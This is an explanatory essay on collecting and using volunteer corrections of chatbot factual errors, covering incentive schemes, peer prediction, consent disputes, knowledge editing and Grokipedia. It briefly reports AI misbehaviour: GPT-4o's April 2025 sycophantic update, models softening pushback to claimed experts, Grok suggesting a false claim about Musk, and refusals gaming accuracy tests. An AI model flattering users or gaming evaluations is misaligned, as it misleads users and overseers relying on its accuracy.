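Payment can make people do less if it replaces a motive they already had, an effect economists call crowding out. In "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All" (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who received only a fixed fee for taking part answered about 28 correctly on average. Students offered an extra tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer averaged 23, while those offered one or three shekels averaged between 34 and 35. The students may have taken the tiny payment to mean that their effort was worth very little.

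Mellström and Johannesson (2008) found a similar effect in Sweden when they asked students to take the health check required to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered about $7. When women could give the money to charity instead, 53% agreed. Men showed no significant change.

Neither experiment involved correcting facts. Higher payments do attract people, but getting good work from them is harder. Chen, Ho and Kim (2010) posted questions at different prices on Google Answers, a service where people paid for researched replies, and found that higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones. People with better reputations on the site did give better answers. The result on price fits what Recchia and colleagues found, as their well-paid freelancers couldn't improve on GPT-4.

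A developer could instead cover the cost of scanning a manual or visiting an archive, or donate to the car club or local museum. A donation would let volunteers still feel that they are helping, as the charity option did for the Swedish women. But if a company will use the corrections in a product it sells, some volunteers will reasonably want to be paid, and the payment should be more than a token amount.

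### Bounties for confirmed errors

A bounty pays only for errors that turn out to be real. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person to report each mistake in his books, and many recipients have framed the cheque instead of cashing it. The scheme works partly because readers value Knuth's signature more than the money, so they have little reason to send him guesses.

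Larger rewards attract people who submit guesses. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, offered bounties for reporting security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in "Death by a Thousand Slops" (2025) that only about 5% of the reports received in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities, and about 20% were worthless AI-written text. The project ended its bounties in January 2026.

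The economics are simple. If a bounty pays B dollars, a report costs c dollars' worth of effort, and the sender thinks it has a probability p of being right, sending it pays when

p × B > c

With a $20 bounty, someone who spends ten minutes on a report and values that time at $3 needs at least a 15% chance of success to break even, while someone who generates reports with a program at 10 cents each needs only 0.5%.

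The developer has to check the volunteers' error reports. If each of 1,000 reports takes ten minutes to check and 5% are correct, the developer spends about 167 hours, or 3 hours and 20 minutes per real error. If half were correct, it would take 20 minutes per real error.

Penalizing rejected reports discourages guessing. If a confirmed report earns one point and a rejected one loses four, people gain on average only when they are more than 80% sure. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same arithmetic for AI benchmarks. The number of reports a person may have open at once could depend on their points, much as AI note writers' quotas depend on their success rates. Cash deposits would work in theory, but few hobbyists would risk $80 to win $20.

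With a chatbot, unlike with Knuth's books, people can also ask the same question repeatedly until they get a wrong answer, then claim the bounty. The developer could avoid this by choosing the answers itself and paying only for errors in those.

### Paying for honesty when nobody can look up the answer

Bounties require someone to confirm the error. Peer prediction removes that requirement by comparing a person's report with other people's. The simplest version pays two people whenever their reports agree.

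Paying people for matching a random partner's answer discourages honesty from someone who knows more than everyone else. If 80% of others believe that the river west of Goldsboro is the Neuse, an angler who honestly names the Little River will match a partner only 20% of the time, and would earn four times as much on average by naming the Neuse. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so someone who knows the answer may still say Florida.

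Scoring volunteers by simple agreement also rewards those who don't check anything. Suppose 5% of statements are false and two checkers each judge 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of statements. An honest checker says "true" 86% of the time, so a partner who always says "true" without reading would agree with them on 86% of statements.

A method by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) fixes this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. You and a partner each judge many statements. You gain a point if your verdict on a statement matches your partner's, and lose a point if it matches your partner's verdict on a different statement, chosen at random from those you did not judge. The two honest checkers agree on 82% of statements but would agree by chance on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76%, so each earns an average of 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06 points per statement.

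| Approach | Simple agreement | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both check honestly | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| You always say "true", your partner is honest | 0.86 | 0 |
| Both always say "true" | 1.00 | 0 |

Honest checking now earns the highest reward, but that reward is only 0.06, which luck could easily outweigh. The developer can increase it by adding statements it knows are false. If half the statements are false, chance agreement falls to 50% and honest checkers earn 0.32.

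The correction sometimes makes honesty more rewarding for the angler too. Suppose the statement is "The Neuse lies west of Goldsboro", and 20% of other checkers call it false, compared with 14% for a typical statement. Honestly calling it false then earns 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 on average, while calling it true earns 0.80 − 0.86 = −0.06. The honest answer earns more because "false" is more common than usual, much as in the surprisingly popular rule. But if only 10% call it false, the honest answer earns −0.04 and repeating the common mistake earns 0.04.

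### When people know more than they can report

The calculation above assumes that each checker believes a statement is either true or false, but people have degrees of doubt. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies what happens when people have to reduce those degrees of doubt to one of two labels.

In the paper's main example, each person's impression follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the organiser asks people to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1. Someone with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but they expect a partner's impression to be closer to average, so they see only a 48% chance that the partner will say "high". If people are rewarded simply for matching their partner, this person does better by saying "low". Once people just above 0.1 do this, those slightly higher have the same reason to switch, and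 eventually everyone says "low".

Subtracting chance agreement stops this slide, but in the same example people's cutoff then drifts to zero wherever the organiser sets it, so they end up calling half the items "high". If doubts about AI answers followed such a curve, checkers would drift towards flagging half of all statements, when perhaps only 5% are false. Real doubts are probably lopsided, so the cutoff would settle somewhere else, but the developer still couldn't choose where. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for three grades, such as low, medium and high, which the organiser then converts into two. This gives the organiser more cutoffs that people have no incentive to abandon.

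### Rewarding knowledge that takes effort

Scoring volunteers by their agreement can reward superficial work, even after correcting for chance. Kong and Schoenebeck describe students who grade each other's essays by looking only at the grammar. Their grades agree more than chance would predict, though nobody has read the argument. Volunteers checking AI answers could likewise agree by accepting whatever the first search result says.

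One solution is to pay people for the information they add beyond what is easy to get. In a worked example, graders can look at an essay's length, its writing or its quality, and someone who judges quality learns the other two along the way. Because good writing usually accompanies good quality, a grader who stops at the writing provides nearly 99% as much information about other graders' reports as one who also judges quality. Paying for total information therefore gives graders almost no reason to judge quality. But if we already know what others thought of the length and writing, judging quality provides 2.8 times as much information about their quality grades as stopping at the writing.

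The organiser has to weight quality information about 760 times as heavily as writing information to make judging quality worthwhile for the two graders who can do it with the least effort. Most of the reward then depends on unusual essays, such as a well-argued one full of writing mistakes.

For AI answers, a developer could ask each checker for two verdicts: what a quick search suggests and what they believe. The developer would then compare checkers only on statements where their quick-search verdicts matched. Two people who both spotted a mistake on the popular web page would earn extra, but people who just repeated the search result would not. Like Kong and colleagues' way of ranking answers, this method assumes that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say.

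Other assumptions are harder to meet when few people know the subject:

- At least two people must do the difficult work. If only one person knows the Moskvitch 402, nobody can match what that person adds.
- Checkers must judge several similar statements, and many more if the organiser doesn't know in advance which information is easy and which is hard. Engine sizes and river names are not interchangeable.
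- People must not coordinate on something irrelevant. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who base their marks on an essay's first word. Two friends could likewise agree to flag every statement that contains a date, and they would match far more often than chance.
- Their errors must be reasonably independent, or members of a club would earn money for repeating a shared mistake.

For most niche facts, random audits work better than peer prediction. A fact such as an engine size can usually be found, though finding it may be expensive. A developer could use manuals or archives to investigate one statement in 20, chosen at random, and pay 20 times as much for a correct verdict on it. Checkers would earn the same on average as if the developer had investigated every statement, and a lone expert would have no reason to copy the majority. Peer prediction is more useful for matters of judgment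 that no document can settle, provided enough knowledgeable people take part.

### Whether volunteers agreed to this use

People who help a community for free may object when an AI company benefits from their work. In May 2024, Stack Overflow announced that it would give OpenAI access to its archive, which OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* describes as more than 59 million questions and answers. Some users complained that nobody had asked for their consent and tried to delete their answers or replace them with protest messages.

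Stack Overflow reversed the changes and suspended accounts. One user who had rewritten their highest-rated answers said that moderators restored the posts within an hour and suspended the account for seven days, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the moderators justified this by saying that posts are part of a collective work and can be deleted only in exceptional cases. That rule protects readers who rely on an answer, but it also kept contributors from withdrawing work they had given under different circumstances. It is hard to tell whether the dispute drove people away, because posting had already fallen by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, within six months of ChatGPT's release.

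iNaturalist faced a similar protest in June 2025, when it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm. It planned to use generative AI to explain how to tell species apart, apparently by drawing on volunteers' comments. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that users objected to the technology's environmental cost, feared that it would spread false identification advice, and worried that it would devalue taxonomists' work. Some said they would delete their accounts. In the forum thread *What is this*, one identifier called it "a bit bleak" to imagine years of hard-won knowledge "reprocessed and blended" without any human element.

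Unlike Stack Overflow, iNaturalist changed its approach to the project. It apologised for communicating poorly, said Google would get no special access to users' data, and promised to drop the tool if it proved unhelpful or too flawed. It then asked people to volunteer their comments. The demonstration version, released in December 2025, used comments from 28 experienced identifiers and four staff members, and linked each summary to the comments behind it, according to iNaturalist (2025).

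Users still disagreed after being asked first. Some said the links would encourage them to write more useful comments, while another said that every claim about AI being better or faster "lowers my motivation to identify". Forum posts can't show how many people contributed more or less afterwards.

The summaries also showed why such a tool still needs its volunteers. The summary for the ladybird *Hippodamia convergens* recommended looking for two converging lines behind the head. In *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, one amateur described using this summary and discovering, while confirming other people's sightings, that two related species can have the same lines. The summary didn't mention these closer lookalikes because the volunteers' comments had compared the ladybird with a different group. Rarer species often had no summary, because iNaturalist required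 at least 50 comments from three or more people.

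## Using corrections to improve the model

Volunteers' corrections only help people once the developer uses them to change the model's answers. It can do that in four ways, two of which change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

| Use | What goes in | What changes | Does the fix reach related facts? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The right statement and its source | The text the model reads before answering | Sometimes | The model trusts an outdated or false entry |
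| Direct edit | A subject, a relation and the new answer | A small part of the weights | Rarely | Other facts change too |
| Test question | A question, the right answer and the known error | Nothing in the model, but perhaps which version the developer releases | No | A better score that doesn't reflect better accuracy |
| Training | Corrected answers, or a reward for giving them | Many of the weights | Unpredictably | The model learns to please people, or gets other facts wrong |

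### Looking up the correction when answering

With retrieval, the developer stores "The Little River lies west of Goldsboro" in a database, along with the source and date. When a user asks about rivers near the town, a search program adds that entry to the model's input. The fix can take effect the same day, and the developer can delete the entry if it turns out to be wrong.

A good fix also changes the answers to related questions. If someone asks where to launch a canoe just west of Goldsboro, the answer should now include the Little River, but the model should still answer that the Neuse runs past the town. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls changes to related facts ripple effects, which are positive when a fact changes as it should and negative when a fact that should have stayed the same changes by accident.

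The RippleEdits benchmark tests for both. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), retrieval scored 0.44 on it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, while three methods that alter the model itself scored between 0.14 and 0.17. Retrieval also scored highest on an older model, at 0.40. Larger models are probably better at working out what a correction implies, but these scores are a reason to test related questions before calling an error fixed.

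The model may also rely too heavily on what it retrieves. In one test from *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026), a model receives a stored note containing a fact's old value. The developer should recheck entries that will go out of date, such as the name of a museum's curator, but an engine size from the 1950s doesn't need rechecking for this reason. Even when a model retrieves the right text, it can misread it, as Google's AI Overview did with a page about Goldsboro.

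### Editing the fact inside the model

A developer can edit the model directly, without a database, by specifying a subject, a relation and a new answer, such as "Goldsboro, river to the west, Little River". An algorithm then calculates a small change to the weights that makes the model give that answer.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates how much a complete edit has to change. Suppose someone edits a model to name a different person as the musician Prince's sibling. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should give the new person's profession. It should also name the new sibling when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson" or the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

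The low RippleEdits scores suggest that current methods often fail such checks. They can also corrupt facts that the checks don't cover. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose which related facts to test in advance, so they can't tell which other facts an edit has corrupted. If updates to popular facts spread more errors, as the title says, an edit about the Moskvitch 402 should be safer than one about a famous musician. But a developer with thousands of niche corrections would be making thousands of edits. For facts that few people ask about, retrieval can supply the corrections with less risk.

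### Turning the correction into a test question

OpenAI already tests its models on errors that people report. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company takes ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors, removes identifying details and has the new model answer them. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported that an earlier model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than the model it replaced.

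Real conversations are useful because they contain questions a test writer wouldn't think of. OpenAI's alignment blog adds that hand-written prompts can be narrow and that models may recognise them as tests.

A test made up of questions that an old model got wrong favours its replacement. Suppose two models each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. If users flag all of the old model's errors, it will fail all 100 flagged questions, while the new model will fail only about 10. The new model seems to make 90% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate. Error rates on flagged conversations are also much higher than in normal use, as OpenAI warns. A developer should therefore also test both models on a random sample of questions.

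A model could also do well on both of OpenAI's measures by refusing to answer, because a refusal contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that count only right answers create the opposite problem by teaching models to guess. A test built from corrections should record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The developer also has to keep some corrections out of training, or a better score may only mean that the model has memorised the answers.

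### Training on corrections

A developer can fine-tune a model on corrections, which means training it further on questions paired with the corrected answers. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards those that agree with the correction. Both methods adjust many weights at once, so their side effects are hard to predict.

Fine-tuning may be a poor way to teach rare facts in particular. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that teaching a model facts it didn't already know could make it hallucinate more about other things. Enthusiasts' corrections are largely such facts. Training may be more useful for teaching habits, such as searching before answering questions about old cars, or admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing. These habits can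 help even with cars that nobody has submitted a correction about.

### Whether feedback from ordinary users helps

Enthusiasts will never submit as many corrections as users make in passing while talking to a chatbot. Researchers disagree about whether these passing corrections are useful for training.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write new answers to replace ones that users had complained about. For one version they gave it the complaint as well as the original request, and for the other only the request. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations with one version or the other, and had GPT-4 grade the results.

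On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, training on the answers that used the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it gave worse results in all four, and Vicuna scored lower than before this training (24.5 and 23.4, down from 26.0). Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a noisy signal.

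Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the grading is at fault. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

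They then took the cases where only the revision that used feedback had fixed the problem, and had another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better revision or declare a tie. It chose the fixed one in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The revisions made without feedback were more likely to improve style than content, and Gemini seems to have favored them for their style.

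This matters because a developer with millions of conversations will probably use a model to decide which corrections to keep. The 34% figure comes from 215 cases, so a filter that kept only the revisions the judge preferred would have kept about 73 of the fixes and discarded 142. Worse, it would tend to discard corrections that the model couldn't have made itself, such as an owner's correction of its mistake about the Moskvitch 402's engine. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the fixed one 87.7% of the time if it could also solve the problem without help, but only 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

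The numbers from real conversations are not very reliable, though. An AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with people's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). It also judged revisions by whether they addressed the user's complaint, so giving in to a mistaken complaint could count as a success.

The better evidence comes from 2,000 answers that Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately damaged, for example by swapping one name for another. They knew the right answers, and the kappa was 0.81. Feedback helped there too. When only one revision fixed the error, the judge preferred it in just 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. So AI judges do miss real corrections, but probably less often than the 34% suggests.

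None of this proves that training on feedback works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training any model, so Liu and colleagues' poor results on WildBench could reflect a real problem with such training. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely. Neither study focused on rare facts.

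Developers can still make corrections more useful by asking for the right answer and by separating facts from preferences. On a sample of the damaged answers, the small model fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than correcting an error, and an AI filter judged that only 48% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

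Changing only the false claim in an answer may also help. When the judge compared the original answers with damaged versions that were nearly identical, it preferred the originals at least 96.6% of the time. But those were mostly maths and programming answers, where a model can often work out what is right. It also needs the source for facts it can't work out, such as the name of a river.

### Mistaking approval for correctness

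In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

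The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results from users. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on the 27th, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. It had no test for sycophancy at the time and has since added one to its review process.

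The update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. But ratings are a bad measure of accuracy anyway. A user who believes the Neuse lies west of Goldsboro will probably give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees, and one who has no idea may do the same if the answer is friendly and clear. In the conversations Liu and colleagues studied, some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. A thumbs-down is more useful as a sign that an enthusiast should check the answer. It shouldn't lower the model's reward for a factual claim until someone has checked the claim.

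### How models answer people who claim expertise

A wrong correction can sound authoritative, especially if it comes from someone with a title. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers on it.

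When the user was a student or professor looking for information, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses. They tended to be less direct with professors, for example by calling a false claim "an oversimplification" instead of wrong. They also objected less to a claim from a textbook than to one from a friend. In 29.4% of responses they mixed their objections with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first.

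The softer wording affects how sceptical readers become. In an experiment with 300 people, English and German speakers rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. Only explicit refutation reliably made them more sceptical. Even then, they rated the statements inaccurate in the end less than half the time (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German), compared with about 29% after indirect pushback. Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only after responses that agreed first and then objected indirectly. The responses averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

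Suppose a collector tells a chatbot the wrong production date, and the reply begins by praising the observation. The collector may leave more confident in the mistake, and a program that searches conversations for training data may record the exchange as a successful correction. To avoid this, the developer could remove the collector's credentials and ask the model whether the date is right, since models pushed back more when the prompt just asked them to verify a claim. Starting the model's response with "Wait a minute" also increased pushback, but models then sometimes objected to true statements. The false statements in this study came from academic exam questions, and a model may not know enough about a rare fact to object.

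### Grokipedia, where a model reviews the corrections

Grokipedia is the largest public experiment in letting an AI system judge people's corrections. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched this encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can't edit an article, but they can suggest a change, which xAI's model Grok accepts or rejects with an explanation. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) studied suggestions from roughly the first month on 845 articles that people were also editing on Wikipedia. The articles that attracted the most contributors were about well-known subjects such as Musk, Vladimir Putin and climate change.

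CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and two-thirds of its own. By then, Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It once suggested adding that the Epstein files had never mentioned Musk, a day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

Acceptance rates don't show whether the accepted changes were right, and studies of Grokipedia's accuracy don't isolate the effect of users' suggestions. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared its own AI-written encyclopedia with Grokipedia by checking claims against Wikipedia and the web. Grokipedia's share of false claims was more than twice LLMpedia's, and Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims, compared with 13.3% of LLMpedia's. The comparison wasn't independent, however, and a claim that Wikipedia omits may still be true.

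Some errors are easy to spot without knowing the subject. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist said her father died in May 2021, but cited a Vice article from 2017.

An invented event is harder to correct than a mistake about a real one. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how Grokipedia's article about Savage, a journalist, included invented episodes and cited articles that didn't exist. An experienced Wikipedia editor asked Grok to fix the article using Savage's blog post about the errors. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because the only source was Savage's own blog. As Savage points out, no independent source is likely to say that a made-up event didn't happen.

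They succeeded by finding a date that showed the story was impossible. According to Grokipedia, Savage quoted selectively from a plea agreement in an article of 30 July 2020, and another writer criticised him for it on 4 August. But the agreement didn't exist until 19 August. When the editor added a Justice Department press release about the plea, Grok deleted the claim and accepted the blog post as further evidence. Enthusiasts could use the same approach, for example by citing a factory's opening date to show that it couldn't have built a car in 1955.

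Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including one that reported SpaceX's stock-market listing. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. Grok had approved 76.5% of factual edits before the halt, so a large number of bad suggestions doesn't seem to be the reason for it.

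The halt wasted a lot of volunteer work. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. After Grokipedia rewrote its articles in March, its log also began to list many accepted edits as rejected, even though some of the changes were still in the text. The remaining errors can reach people who never visit Grokipedia, because ChatGPT and Google's AI search cite it.

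### Deliberate false corrections

Some people will submit corrections they know are false, to promote a product, damage a rival or play a joke. DiResta and Robertson note that Grokipedia's logs contain spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically, alongside real corrections. They also report that 97% of suggestions were labeled as factual updates, but a careful liar would use that label too. Rare facts are an easy target because few sources contradict a false claim about them.

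A useful safeguard is to judge contributors by their previous corrections instead of their general standing. Evidence from Stack Overflow, where people can suggest edits to each other's posts, supports this. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that, of the features it examined, the share of a person's earlier edits that reviewers had accepted best predicted whether the next would be accepted. Reputation points were less reliable. Acceptance rose from 66% for people with the fewest points to 94% for those with 1,201 to 1,400, then fell to 89% in the next group.

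But someone can build a good record with true corrections and then submit a false one. Random audits help against people who do this repeatedly. If the developer thoroughly investigates 5% of accepted corrections, the chance of catching at least one of a person's n false ones is

1 − 0.95^n

The chance of catching someone is 64% if they submit 20 false corrections and 92% if they submit 50, but only 5% if they submit one. After catching someone, the developer should recheck everything else that person submitted. It should also limit how many unaudited corrections it accepts from one account, and require a second opinion from someone unconnected to the submitter, since members of a coordinated group can endorse each other's corrections.

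The developer must also decide how sure to be before rejecting a correction. *CourtGuard* (2026) applies an AI system to Wikipedia edits. One side of the system argues that an edit is vandalism, and the other argues that the editor meant well. A model then decides, with instructions to call the edit vandalism only if it is at least 90% sure. This threshold protects well-meaning newcomers, and another editor can quickly undo any vandalism that gets through.

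Developers should leave a correction out of the training data unless there is good evidence that it is right. The threshold works like the penalty for rejected reports. If a new error does four times as much harm as a fix does good, the developer should accept only corrections that are more than 80% likely to be right. It can treat the rest as undecided, without accusing anyone of vandalism.

Corrections should also spend some time in the retrieval database before the developer trains on them. Users and other enthusiasts can then see the new answer and object to it, and the developer can remove a bad correction in seconds. Once a false correction is in the weights, the developer has to retrain the model or risk another edit to fix it. The developer should therefore keep a list of the corrections used in each training round, with their sources and contributors, so it can leave out the bad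 ones next time.
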